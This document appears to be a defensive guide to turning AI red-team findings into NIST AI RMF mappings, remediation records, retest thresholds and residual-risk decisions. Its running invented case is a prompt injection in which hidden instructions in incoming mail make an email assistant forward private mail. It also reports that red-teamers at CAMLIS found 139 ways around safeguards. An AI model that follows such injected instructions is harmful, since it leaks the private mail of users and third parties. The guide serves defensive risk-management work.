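Suppose A is the set {1, 2}, B is {2, 3} and C is {3, 4}. A intersects with B, and B intersects with C, but A and C have no elements in common. In other chains of two "intersects with" relations, the items at the ends might overlap, or one might even contain the other, so the two mappings alone aren't enough to determine how those items are related.

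In the SCF mapping, for example, Manage 1.2, on which risks to treat first, and Manage 3.1, on third-party resources, both intersect with IAO-05, a control for tracking known deficiencies, with a strength of 8. This doesn't mean that ranking risks is related to monitoring suppliers, since a company could rank the email assistant's flaw correctly and never look at the supplier of its model. The high scores don't show which part of IAO-05 each subcategory overlaps with. At least seven AI RMF subcategories intersect with IAO-05, so software that linked every two subcategories sharing this control would create at least 21 pairs.

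Subset and equal relationships do carry through a chain, as long as the mappers used the same rationale throughout. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, and the same goes for "equal". Readers can use this to check a mapping for contradictions. The SCF mapping rates both Measure 2.2 and Measure 3.1 as equal to AAT-17, a control for preventing harm by tracking risks, which implies that the two measures are equal to each other. But Measure 2.2 is about protecting the people who take part in evaluations, while Measure 3.1 is about tracking risks over time, so at least one row must be wrong. It is probably the row for Measure 2.2, because the description of AAT-17 closely follows the text of Measure 3.1. A company that trusted both rows could enter the email assistant's flaw in its risk register and wrongly conclude that this also met the requirement to protect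 evaluation participants.

Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn that, in a chain of "supports" relations, A may support B in a different way than B supports C. They add that software can automatically convert most set relations into "supports" relations, but not "intersects with". That relation doesn't record what the overlap is, so a person has to go back and read both items.

Mappings also go out of date. NIST is revising the AI RMF, and it relies on outside organisations to submit new versions of the mappings in its public catalogue. According to *OLIR*, a page from a small open project, the catalogue does not automatically flag a mapping when one of the mapped documents changes.

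### Whether two people would agree

Mapping a finding takes judgment, so it matters whether a second competent person would map it the same way. Scarfone and colleagues write that mappers differ in their assumptions and methods and may not document their perspective. They recommend that a mapper start with a sample and have other experts review it.

The publisher of the Secure Controls Framework mapped many of the AI RMF's subcategories twice, because the Generative AI Profile repeats them, and some of the results differ. The second mapping is in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026), and both files are dated 27 March 2026. In the AI RMF file, Govern 1.1 is a subset of the control on legal compliance, with a strength of 10. In the profile's file, it only intersects with that control, with a strength of 5. Govern 1.4 and Govern 4.1 each have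 a pair of rows that differ in the same way. For Govern 1.5, on periodic review, one file lists eight controls and the other lists two, and no control appears in both.

The mappers may have had a good reason, such as reading the subcategories more narrowly in a document about generative AI, though neither file contains that explanation. This is also one publisher's work, and it concerns documents, not findings. Still, an organisation whose business is mapping frameworks mapped practically the same subcategory text differently in the two files.

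A direct test would give the same findings to several assessors, keep them apart and compare the results. The comparison would need to allow for chance. Imagine that two assessors each choose 12 of the 72 subcategories for the email assistant and have six in common. They agree on those six and on the 54 that neither chose, which is 60 out of 72, or 83%. That sounds good, but most subcategories have so little to do with the finding that two people choosing at random would agree on about 72% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

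κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.83 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.4 is mediocre. This kappa measures only whether the assessors chose the same labels, so both could choose Map 4.2 and still disagree about whether the company had achieved it.

### The CAMLIS exercise

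In October 2024, red-teamers tried out NIST's Generative AI Profile on real products in an exercise held alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, which the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised with an unnamed US government partner. Its aims were to find weaknesses in the products and in their owners' security, and to assess how useful the profile was as a framework for evaluating the risks of generative AI and the suggested mitigations.

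The organisers chose the red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online event, part of the pilot of a NIST programme called ARIA. Any adult US resident could enter that event, and 457 people enrolled. Entrants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers. The CAMLIS targets were more like the email assistant. Four owners submitted models or applications, the scenarios involved office software, and the products' abilities included generating video and reasoning over documents.

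Working in two teams, the red-teamers first tried to make the products misbehave in ways described by six risk categories, then judged how useful the categories had been. This design is sensible because the people judging the categories had just used them.

The results are much harder to assess because Kennedy and colleagues published only a short account of the design, with no detailed results. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that around 40 participants found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards over two days, and that some of NIST's categories turned out to be too vague to be useful. The full report was never published, reportedly for political reasons. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the team wrote an unpublished report on the vulnerabilities, and hints at why it was withheld by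 noting that this was January 2025.

The complaint about vague categories is second-hand, and without the report outsiders cannot check which categories it concerned or how many participants agreed. It is still plausible, because Kennedy and colleagues cite earlier criticism that popular lists of AI risks are too general for most testing. They designed the exercise partly in response to that criticism, which may also have made participants more alert to the problem. The exercise tested the profile's categories as labels. Its published design does not include working out from a finding which outcomes a company had failed to achieve, or who should act.

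### Automated mapping and the charge of clerical work

In *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, Gautam describes software that does some of this work, a feature of the testing service sold by his employer, HackerOne. Once the service accepts a finding, it automatically adds references to frameworks, including NIST's and MITRE ATLAS, to the customer's report. Gautam presents this as a replacement for slow, error-prone manual spreadsheets. He adds that the result is not a certification and does not guarantee compliance.

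By his account, the attack technique maps to a class of weakness, which then maps to the framework. If the lookup depends only on the class of weakness, every prompt injection finding will receive the same framework references, whether or not the company has an owner for the affected function. This is fine for labels, which a machine will at least apply consistently. An AI agent with access to the company's documents could probably draft claims about evidence too, but somebody would have to check them.

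An engineer at the company might object that the mapping is clerical work. After the company fills in the twelve lines of its table, the attack still succeeds in 46 of 200 attempts, and the people who worked on the mapping for two days could have been fixing the problem. The engineer might add that if software can produce the framework references as soon as a finding comes in, they can hardly reflect much thought about this company.

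The testers could show that the assistant forwards private mail, but only the mapping showed that nobody owned the permission to send it, that the component list left out incoming mail, and that no one had planned to repeat the test when the model changed. The missing owner is the most serious gap, because nobody clearly has the authority to take the permission away. The example is invented, so it cannot show how often a mapping uncovers such gaps. Gautam reports that governance teams often map controls to systems that nobody has attacked, whereas a mapping that starts from a finding is at least based on a real failure. He also cites HackerOne's finding that fewer than half of security teams continuously test for prompt injection. HackerOne sells that testing, but Gautam's point about untested systems doesn't depend on the figure.

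The engineer is right about labels and timing. If the assistant is already in use, the company should restrict its sending function that afternoon and do the table later, since NIST lets organisations carry out the framework's functions in any order. The company can settle the rest of the argument by checking whether any line in the table gave it a task or a name it did not have before, because without one the mapping was only clerical work.

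## From a mapped finding to a fix

The mapping gave the company with the email assistant a list of gaps and tasks, but the attack still succeeds in 46 of 200 attempts. The company now has to decide which risks to treat first (Manage 1.2) and how to respond to the most serious ones (Manage 1.3).

### Which findings come first

NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's page on this function, lists the criteria for ranking risks as "impact, likelihood, or available resources or methods". The "or" lets companies choose which criterion to use. Suppose the company also has a website chatbot that visitors can trick into insulting a competitor. An engineer can fix the chatbot in an hour, while the assistant needs a month of work. The company could fix the assistant first because of its greater impact, or the chatbot first because it needs fewer resources, and either order is consistent with Manage 1.2. Fixing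 the chatbot first is harmless here, but a company that always did the quickest job first could close dozens of findings a year and never reach the worst one.

The NIST Playbook narrows the choice somewhat. It suggests giving more oversight and resources to systems for which the organisation tolerates little risk, and prioritising risks that involve physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance or harm to people. The assistant's flaw qualifies for priority because the mailbox contains other people's messages.

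Manage 1.3 applies only to risks that the organisation rates as high priority, so a company that rates nothing as high has no responses to plan. It also sets no deadline, so a company could write an excellent plan for the assistant and still satisfy Manage 1.3 a year later without having acted on it.

### The four responses

NIST does not define the four responses it lists under Manage 1.3, so the definitions in this table follow ordinary usage in risk management.

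| Response | Meaning | For the email assistant | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigate | Make the harm less likely or less severe | Filter incoming text; ask the employee to confirm before mail leaves the company | Succeeds less often |
| Transfer | Have someone else bear the financial loss | Buy insurance, or make the supplier liable by contract | None |
| Avoid | Stop the activity that creates the risk | Remove the power to send mail | Cannot send mail out |
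| Accept | Proceed with the known risk | Leave the assistant as it is and record the decision | None |

The company chose to mitigate the risk with two safeguards. The filter reduces the number of hidden instructions that reach the model. The confirmation step can stop the ones that get through, but only if the employee reads what she is approving, and someone who confirms 60 messages a day may stop reading them.

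Avoiding the risk would be simpler and more certain. If the assistant couldn't send email, it could still draft replies for the employee to send herself. Under Manage 2.1, an organisation should also consider alternatives that don't use AI, and an ordinary mail rule can forward invoices to the accounts department without following any instructions in them. But the company would lose some convenience, and that convenience may be why it bought the assistant. Avoidance also covers only the activity that the company stops, so hidden instructions could still make the assistant put a false statement in a summary.

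Transferring a risk reduces only part of it as NIST defines risk, because the AI RMF counts harm to individuals as well as to the organisation. For Manage 2.2, NIST suggests reviewing insurance policies, warranties and contracts when planning a transfer. Suppose a leak would cost the company $400,000 and an insurer would pay all but $50,000. The company's loss falls by 88%, but recording only that figure in the risk register would overstate the reduction, because the attack still works as often as before and the attacker still gets the merger agreement. The insurance payment goes to the company, and the people whose messages were in the mailbox may get nothing.

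Transferring risk can improve security indirectly. An insurer may require a confirmation step before it offers cover, and a supplier that has to pay for leaks has a reason to improve its model. In both cases the new safeguard, not the transfer, lowers the attack's success rate, so the company should record the safeguard as mitigation and test it. Insurance is best suited to the losses that remain possible after the company has done what it reasonably can against the attack.

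Accepting the risk may be reasonable for a mailbox that receives only newsletters. Acceptance differs from neglect because someone with the authority to accept the risk has considered it and recorded the decision. A company can also combine responses, for example by removing the sending function for the merger team, adding safeguards for everyone else and insuring against the remaining losses.

### Where the controls come from

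The AI RMF's subcategories are outcomes, so none of them specifies a safeguard such as a confirmation step. The company needs a second document for that.

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is the obvious place to start. It is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, from which federal agencies choose their safeguards. NIST is preparing overlays for AI, each a selection of these controls adjusted to a particular situation. To build them, NIST matches the attacks in its AI 100-2 taxonomy to controls, identifies the controls that an organisation with moderate-level security should already have, and tailors the selection to each use of AI (NIST, 2026).

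The latest overlay text is an outline from January 2026. It covers only predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants, and has 11 worked examples of controls and a longer list of candidates. Some of these controls still suit the email assistant. AC-06 (least privilege) limits every user and program to the access it needs, and the outline extends it to AI agents. The candidates also include validating input (SI-10), filtering output (SI-15) and penetration testing (CA-08).

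The overlays that would fit the assistant better are due later. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Guide for AI Security Control Overlays* reports that the original concept paper's example of an AI agent was an "enterprise copilot" that creates calendar entries, which is close to the assistant. But NIST planned to release the volume on agents last. It intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, had a new name by 20 October 2026 but listed no draft newer than the January outline. The overlays will be optional, since NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of their suggestions as they like.

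MITRE published a more complete set of controls in April 2025. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) identifies 100 SP 800-53 controls that AI may affect. It lists threats such as data poisoning and model theft, and assigns controls for each threat to four parts of a system: its environment, the AI platform, the model and the data. It also describes the risk that would remain after each threat's controls are applied, and provides interview questions about each control for assessors to ask the system's owners.

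*SAFE-AI* covers the risks relevant to the assistant in more than one entry. It explicitly mentions prompt attacks on language models under "insecure deserialization", the name of an older software flaw in which a program runs code hidden in data that it loads. The main control in that entry is SI-10, which corresponds to the company's filter. The entry omits least privilege, which appears under "sensitive information disclosure", where Kressel and colleagues describe attackers who craft prompts to extract information from data sources connected to the AI. A team that read only the first entry might therefore build the filter and leave the assistant's permissions unchanged. That would be a mistake because, according to *SAFE-AI*'s note on remaining risk, even carefully sanitised input may exploit unknown flaws in a neural network.

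The Cyber AI Profile also consists of outcomes, like the Cybersecurity Framework it is based on, but it points to controls for each one. The December 2025 draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For each subject, it gives every outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 ("foundational"). Managing access permissions has priority 1 for securing AI systems. Choosing and tracking risk responses has priority 3, with only the comment that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

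Both the priorities and that comment will probably disappear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports that the draft attracted more than 1,400 comments and that some commenters found the priorities unclear. NIST now prefers to drop them because the right order depends on the sector and the organisation, and because a low rating could make it harder for a security team to justify spending on something its company urgently needs. Without the priorities, a small company with no test results would have less help deciding where to start. The company with the email assistant would lose little, since its own result of 46 successes in 200 attempts is a better guide to its priorities than a general ranking.

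Commenters also objected that the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply" could hide problems specific to language models, including prompt attacks. NIST proposes to say instead that it identified no AI-specific considerations for a cybersecurity programme. The new wording describes what NIST did more accurately, but readers could still take it to mean that no such considerations exist.

NIST had planned to release the next draft in 2026. By mid-November, its *Cyber SI Profile* project page still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no draft after December 2025.

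The financial sector has had its own AI RMF since February 2026, with 230 controls, or a little over three for every subcategory in NIST's framework. A bank therefore has much less to work out for itself than a company that starts from the subcategories alone. A company in another sector could also borrow from it, but would have to check which controls reflect duties specific to financial firms.

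| Document | What it adds to the AI RMF | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 overlays | Controls adapted to particular uses of AI | Outline for predictive AI only, January 2026 |
| *SAFE-AI* | Controls for each threat, remaining risks, questions for assessors | Published April 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity outcomes for AI, with pointers to controls | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
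| Financial sector's AI RMF | 230 controls for financial firms | Published February 2026 |

If the company had to fix the assistant this month, *SAFE-AI* would probably be the most useful of the four, because it is finished and covers language models. The January outline is worth reading alongside it for its wording on agents.

### From an outcome to a test

The company can trace its response from the AI RMF down to something an engineer can check:

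| Step | For the email assistant |
|---|---|
| AI RMF outcome | Manage 1.3: plan and document a response to the risk |
| Response | Mitigate, partly by restricting outgoing mail |
| Cybersecurity outcome | PR.AA-05: access permissions follow the principle of least privilege |
| Control | SP 800-53 AC-06, least privilege |
| Setting | The mail server refuses outside mail from the assistant unless the employee has approved that message from her own login |
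| Test | Use the assistant's account to send 20 messages to an outside address without approval; the server must refuse all 20 |

The company has to link Manage 1.3 to PR.AA-05 itself, although NIST has promised that the finished Cyber AI Profile will include mappings to the AI RMF. For PR.AA-05, the draft by Megas and colleagues recommends granting AI agents only the permissions their role requires, and cites AC-06 as a reference. The company also has to work out the last two steps itself, because a general catalogue doesn't cover how a particular mail server handles approvals.

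The setting has to be in the mail server. If the company only added "always ask before sending" to the model's instructions, a hidden message could tell the model to ignore them. The server does not follow instructions in messages, so nothing in a message can change its rule.

Unlike the original attack, this test should give the same result every time. If the server lets even one of the 20 messages through, the control is broken and somebody can look for the cause. But a pass shows only that the control works. An attacker might still get the assistant to present a stolen document as a routine reply, and the employee might approve it. So the company also has to repeat the original attack on the whole system.

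### The remediation record

A plan needs someone to carry it out and a way to tell when it is finished. The company's remediation record might look like this, with all details invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Hidden instructions in incoming mail make the assistant forward private mail: 46 of 200 attempts, 12 October 2026 |
| Response | Mitigate |
| Owner | Head of mail systems |
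| Interim safeguard | Sending outside the company switched off from 12 October |
| Fix | Filter on incoming text; confirmation before mail leaves the company |
| Deadline for the fix | 13 November 2026 |
| Retest | By 20 November, by testers who did not build the fix |
| Condition for closing | At most 4 successes in 200 attempts with the original messages, and at most 4 in 200 with messages adapted to the fix |
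| Reopen if | The model, its instructions, the filter or the assistant's permissions change and the retest fails |

The owner should be one person with the power to make the change, because an owner without control over the mail server would have to spend the month asking others for help. The mapping showed that no team owned the permission to send mail, so naming an owner also fills that gap.

The interim safeguard protects the mailboxes while the engineers work. Without it, anyone with the employee's address would have a month to try the attack before the deadline of 13 November. The record should include the date the safeguard started and how someone checked it, since an instruction to switch off a function doesn't prove that anybody switched it off.

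US federal agencies keep a similar document called a plan of action and milestones, which sets out how and when they will correct known weaknesses. Kressel and colleagues place it at the end of the assessment step in NIST's older Risk Management Framework. The assessors report their findings, the organisation remediates, and the assessors recheck the affected controls. The plan is then based on the report's findings and recommendations. *SAFE-AI* does not change this procedure for AI.

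A private company can use the same format, but dates in any such plan are easy to move. If the deadline slips to January, the record should show the original date and the reason for the change beside the new one. Otherwise, a finding that has been open for a year can look as though it will soon be fixed.

### Closing a finding that is a rate

The attack on the assistant worked only 23% of the time before the fix, so one failed attempt afterward is little evidence that the fix works. Even five failures in a row would be weak evidence. If the fix had done nothing and attempts were independent, all five would still fail 27% of the time (0.77⁵).

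The record therefore needs to include the number of attempts and the maximum acceptable number of successes. The AI RMF does not specify either. The overlay outline includes a similar idea in its entry on quality metrics (SA-15(01)). NIST does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss their own quality metrics, but it lets each organisation choose the figures.

The company in the example chose a limit of 4 successes in 200 attempts, or 2%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have an 18% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 93% before the fix. Another company might find 18% far too high for the merger team's mailboxes and choose a lower limit. Each company needs to choose its limit before the retest, because an engineer who sees 3 successes in 200 and then proposes "under 2%" as the standard is only describing the result.

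The kind of attack tested matters as much as the success rate. After the fix, the original messages succeed in 3 of 200 attempts, which meets the first part of the closing condition. Messages that testers adapted to the filter and the confirmation step succeed in 18 of 200, or 9%, which fails the second part. If the record had mentioned only the original messages, the company would have closed the finding even though a slightly more determined attacker could still succeed.

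A passed retest applies only to the system the testers used. In the overlay outline, NIST recommends scanning for vulnerabilities when a system is deployed, at intervals based on risk, and "after significant AI model or pipeline changes" (RA-05). It is difficult to decide which changes are significant. Megas and colleagues warn that even small changes to an AI system may introduce risks nobody can know in advance, and that making a change and testing the result may be the only way to learn its effects. In the outline's entry on impact analysis (CM-04), NIST similarly warns that minor configuration changes may significantly alter a model's behaviour.

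If nobody can tell in advance whether a change is significant, significance is a poor trigger for a retest. It is safer to follow the company's mapping and retest after every model change, however small the supplier says it is. This is practical for the assistant because a script can send the 200 original messages overnight. Adapting attacks to a new model takes more effort, so the company might do that only for full releases and on a fixed schedule. If a system's tests need weeks of expert work, retesting after every change may not be practical, which would give the company a reason to change models less often.

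### When the flaw is in a supplier's model

The company cannot retrain the model behind its assistant, but it should report the flaw to the supplier, including the messages that worked, the model version and the success rate. For Manage 3.1, NIST suggests applying the organisation's own risk tolerance to third-party systems and setting up a process for third parties to report vulnerabilities in what they supply. Companies need to agree on that process before they have a finding, ideally in the contract, because a customer who discovers an urgent flaw has little time to negotiate one.

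The supplier and the company will usually share the work of a fix. Kressel and colleagues describe most security controls for AI services as "hybrid", meaning that the service provider implements some parts of a control and the organisation using the service implements the rest. They want each party's exact responsibilities worked out and documented. For input validation, the supplier may screen prompts for known attacks while the company filters mail before it reaches the model. If each assumes that the other is filtering, neither will do it. Least privilege is mostly the company's job here, because the supplier doesn't control the company's mail server.

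It makes sense to record the supplier's promised improvement separately from the company's own fix. If the supplier announces that its next release resists hidden instructions, the company can note this and plan a retest, but the announcement does not meet the condition for closing the finding. The new release may resist the hidden instructions in the supplier's test messages but still follow those in the company's. The company may also be able to close its finding while the model remains easy to fool, if the restrictions on sending are strong enough.

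Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed model version for a time, so the company can test the next version before employees use it. If a supplier changes the model without notice, the company can at least run a small set of attacks every night and investigate when the success rate jumps. NIST lists irregular releases, sparse documentation and incomplete change management as warning signs in third-party software. The Playbook suggests decommissioning third-party systems that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. For a small customer, decommissioning may be the only effective response to a supplier that will not cooperate.

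### Switching the system off

Manage 2.4 covers the ability to replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. It also covers who is responsible for doing so. NIST gives five examples of when this may be necessary:

- the system has reached the end of its life;
- the risks exceed the organisation's tolerance;
- adequate mitigation is beyond the organisation's capacity;
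- feasible mitigation would not meet legal requirements or other standards;
- monitoring reveals an impending risk that nobody can mitigate in time.

The last of these applied to the assistant on 12 October, when the company knew about the attack and had no fix. Manage 2.4 covers components as well as whole systems, so the company could disable outside mail and leave the assistant able to summarise messages and draft replies. Manage 2.4 differs from avoidance under Manage 1.3 mainly because it requires a mechanism that works at short notice, even if no one has settled on a long-term response.

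NIST suggests setting thresholds for deactivation in advance and planning a backup. For the assistant, the threshold might be a single confirmed case of private mail going to an unknown address. The backup is easy because employees can send their own mail, but replacing a system that routes thousands of customer complaints a day would be much harder. An organisation that has let its staff forget how to do a job without AI may have no practical way to switch the AI off.

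A person who can switch off the assistant may also be too slow, since it can forward a whole mailbox while its administrator is asleep. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. NIST plans to adapt its main incident-response guidance to AI, including incidents that involve autonomous agents. Until it does, the company could have the mail server automatically block the assistant after, for example, three attempts to contact new outside addresses within a minute. This rule would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but limiting a leak to a few messages is worth the interruptions.

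After a shutdown, the company should preserve the logs and the message that caused the problem before anyone cleans up the mailbox. For incidents, Megas and colleagues suggest reducing a model's access to data, tools or networks, using logs to identify the problem, and restoring a stable backup of the model. The company can do the first two, but it can return to an earlier model only if the supplier still offers one.

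NIST also suggests setting criteria for putting an updated component back into use, and the company can use the closing condition in its remediation record. The fix has met only half of that condition, because adapted attacks still succeed in 18 of 200 attempts. The sending function therefore stays off until the engineers improve the fix or someone authorized to accept the remaining risk does so.

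## Residual risk, risk tolerance and risk acceptance

A person has to know what the email assistant's remaining risk includes before accepting it, and NIST's texts define residual risk in three ways.

### Three definitions

NIST's *Framing Risk* defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment" ("treatment" means response), a definition from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management. Manage 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The Playbook's notes on Manage 1.4 use the term for documented risks that an organisation chooses to accept or transfer, and suggest also marking the risks that received only "minimal mitigation".

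These definitions can give different results for the same risk, even though they sound alike. The original attack messages now succeed in 3 of 200 attempts instead of 46, a cut of more than 90%. Under the ISO definition, the remaining 3 in 200 are residual risk. Under Manage 1.4, they count if "unmitigated" describes parts of risks, but if it describes whole risks, this one is excluded because the company has mitigated it. The Playbook's wording excludes them unless somebody formally accepts them, because a cut of more than 90% is more than minimal mitigation.

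Suppose instead that the company had only bought insurance, which would pay all but $50,000 of a $400,000 loss. Insurance is a form of treatment, so under the ISO definition the residual risk is a $50,000 loss to the company plus all the harm to the people whose mail leaked. Under the other two definitions, the whole risk is residual, because the company transferred it and did nothing to mitigate it.

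An attack that nobody at the company has thought of, perhaps one with instructions hidden in a picture, meets both of the framework's definitions of residual risk, because it remains after treatment and is unmitigated. But Manage 1.4 is about documenting residual risk, and the company cannot document an attack it does not know about. The Playbook's definition covers only documented risks, so it excludes this one. The company can at least record what it did not test, which fits Measure 1.1, on documenting the risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure.

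Finally, visitors can trick the website chatbot into insulting a competitor. Suppose the company ranked this finding low and then forgot about it. Manage 1.3 covers only high-priority risks, so nobody planned a response. Under a strict reading of the ISO definition, this risk isn't residual because it was never treated. It isn't residual under the Playbook's definition either, since nobody accepted, transferred or mitigated it.

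| Case | Remaining after treatment | Sum of unmitigated risks | Accepted, transferred or minimally mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut by more than 90% | The last part counts | Unclear | Counts only if someone accepts it |
| Insured and nothing else | Counts, less the insurer's share | Counts in full | Counts in full |
| Unknown | Counts | Counts, but nobody can document it | Does not count |
| Known but untreated | Doubtful | Counts in full | Does not count |

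The disagreement over the forgotten chatbot is probably the most serious in practice. Low-ranked findings tend to be numerous, and a company that followed the Playbook's wording could list three accepted risks and leave out forty that nobody had looked at since the test. Manage 1.4 covers those forty but may leave out the last 3 in 200. A safer definition for a security record is all the risk that remains once the organisation has finished responding, including what is left of the risks it reduced and all of the risks it left alone. This amounts to the ISO definition with "do nothing" counted as a treatment.

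### Adding risks together

The word "sum" in Manage 1.4 causes separate trouble, because risks add up properly only under certain conditions.

Residual risks need a common unit before they can be added together. A company might measure leaked mail in dollars, an outage in hours and an insulting chatbot in complaints. Scoring everything as 1 for low, 2 for medium and 3 for high doesn't solve this, because three trivial findings would then equal one disaster. CVSS severity scores can't be added either, since two findings rated 7.5 would total 15 on a scale that ends at 10.

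NIST is working on a version of this problem for technology risk in general. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft guide for NIST, explains how an organisation can use its risk registers as input to a risk profile for the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), this approach describes risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with non-technical ones. This would help the company decide where to spend its money, but it would still have three different kinds of amounts unless it converted the mission and reputational ones into dollars. It would also have to put a dollar value on a stranger's privacy, and the most readily available figure, the company's expected fines and settlements, measures only its own loss.

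Even when all risks are expressed in dollars, adding them up can count the same harm twice. Suppose the testers record two findings: hidden instructions in an email can make the assistant forward the merger agreement, and so can hidden instructions in a calendar invitation. Both attacks depend on the assistant being able to send mail outside the company without a check. The company estimates a 30% chance that the email attack succeeds this year and a 20% chance that the invitation attack does. A leak of the agreement would cost $400,000, and a second leak of the same document would cost nothing more.

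Adding the two expected losses gives $120,000 + $80,000 = $200,000. The correct figure depends on how the two attacks are related:

| Relation between the attacks | Chance of at least one leak | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| They never both succeed in the same year | 50% | $200,000 |
| They are independent | 44% | $176,000 |
| The invitation attack succeeds only in years when the email attack does | 30% | $120,000 |

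Because the attacks share a cause, the bottom row is probably closer to the truth than the top, so the sum could be too high by as much as two-thirds. The sum could also lead the company to buy the wrong fix. Suppose a filter costing $60,000 a year would stop the email attack but not the invitations. It would appear to remove $120,000 of risk, but if the bottom row is right, it only lowers the expected loss from $120,000 to $80,000, so it costs more than it saves. Checking outgoing mail would stop both attacks, but neither finding points to that fix in a list sorted by score.

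The total also depends on how the testers record their findings. If they record ten attack messages as ten findings instead of one, the total grows tenfold even though the assistant is no more dangerous.

Sums of risk scores can also be too low. For example, one finding might be that outsiders can plant instructions in the assistant, and another that the assistant can open the payroll folder. Each might deserve a low score on its own, but together they let an outsider read everyone's salary.

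Expected losses can be added whether or not they are independent, as long as each loss is separate, but the chance of a very bad year depends on how the losses are related. If ten departments each run their own assistant, and each has a 5% chance of a $400,000 loss in a year, the expected total is $200,000. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing more than $1 million, which takes at least three losses, is about 1.2%. If all ten assistants run on the same rented model and fail together after a bad update, there is a 5% chance of losing $4 million. A company that could survive losing $1 million but not $4 million would want to know which situation it faced, and it couldn't tell from the expected total.

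NIST may have used "sum" to mean "all of them together" rather than an arithmetic total. That reading is reasonable because, in the Playbook, NIST suggests recording residual risks in the risk response plans and does not mention a total. It gives a list, which is much more useful here. The company could group the findings by cause, note which ones make each other worse, and have someone write an overall assessment. Problems arise when a team takes the definition literally and reports a single number on a dashboard.

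### Inherent, current and target risk

Risk registers often have columns for inherent, current and target risk as well as residual risk. In ordinary usage, inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards, current risk is the risk with today's safeguards, and target risk is the level the organisation wants to reach.

The original result for the email assistant, 46 successes in 200 attempts, was the current risk on 12 October, not the inherent risk, because the rented model already had the supplier's safeguards when the testers attacked it. The inherent risk is the risk without those safeguards, which a customer usually cannot test. The distinction rarely matters for the decision, since the company will never run the assistant without them. It does matter if somebody uses the gap between inherent and residual risk to show how much the company's own controls have reduced the risk, because the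 supplier's safeguards account for part of that gap.

Current risk can change within hours. When the company switched off outside mail, the current risk of forwarding private mail to a stranger fell to about zero, although nobody had fixed anything. If the company turns the function back on with the filter and the confirmation step, the current risk will be whatever remains with those controls in place.

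The target was at most 4 successes in 200 attempts, both for the original messages and for adapted ones. If a project manager had entered "4 in 200" in the residual risk column on the day the company approved the plan, the figure would have been a forecast, and it would have been wrong for the adapted attacks. A register with only one column for risk after treatment makes it easy to mistake a forecast for a test result. Putting a date and the word "planned" or "tested" beside each figure prevents this with little effort.

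### Tolerance

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". The AI RMF does not prescribe a tolerance. Laws, industry norms and the organisation's own priorities may affect it, and NIST expects it to change over time. Where no established guidelines exist, organisations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. NIST concedes that tolerances for AI are still hard to specify, which may make a risk management framework difficult to use in some settings for now.

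The AI RMF sets one limit. If a system presents unacceptable risks, such as when severe harm is already occurring or significant harm is imminent, development and deployment should cease safely until the organisation can manage the risks. An email assistant from which attackers are already stealing data would qualify. One that has only failed a test is harder to classify, because whether harm is imminent depends on whether anyone is trying the attack.

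To guide a decision, a risk tolerance needs a quantity and a period, as in "at most a 1% chance per year that an outsider obtains a merger document through the assistant". Many organisations instead write "we have a low tolerance for security risk", which no test result could conflict with.

The company can derive the test's limit on successful attacks from such a statement. Suppose it expects ten adapted attempts a year on the merger team's mailboxes and treats them as independent. To keep the yearly chance of a leak at 1%, each attempt may succeed at most 0.1% of the time (1 − 0.99^(1/10)). The adapted attacks succeeded in 9% of attempts, which would mean a 61% chance of at least one leak in a year (1 − 0.91¹⁰). The company had set its limit for closing the finding at 2% without deriving it from any tolerance, so it could have met that limit and still been far outside this tolerance. Checking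 a 0.1% limit would also take far more than 200 attempts.

The estimate of ten attempts is a guess, and a company could get any answer it liked by changing the number. If the company writes the guess down, a colleague can at least challenge it.

In January 2023, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) concede that Google's earlier caution may have been greater than the public interest required, but they object that it changed course for a purely commercial reason, to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. NIST's definition of risk tolerance does not rule out such a change, because readiness to bear a risk in pursuit of one's objectives naturally grows when a competitor threatens them. The company with the assistant could do the same on a small scale by raising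 its tolerance the week after the retest failed.

### Acceptance

Risk tolerance is a general limit that an organisation sets in advance, whereas risk acceptance is an authorised person's decision to proceed with one known risk.

Accepted risk is usually within an organisation's tolerance. The organisation may also accept a risk that exceeds its tolerance, for example to keep a hospital system running over a weekend, but it should then record this as an exception with an end date. Raising the tolerance instead would hide the exception and apply the looser limit to every other system.

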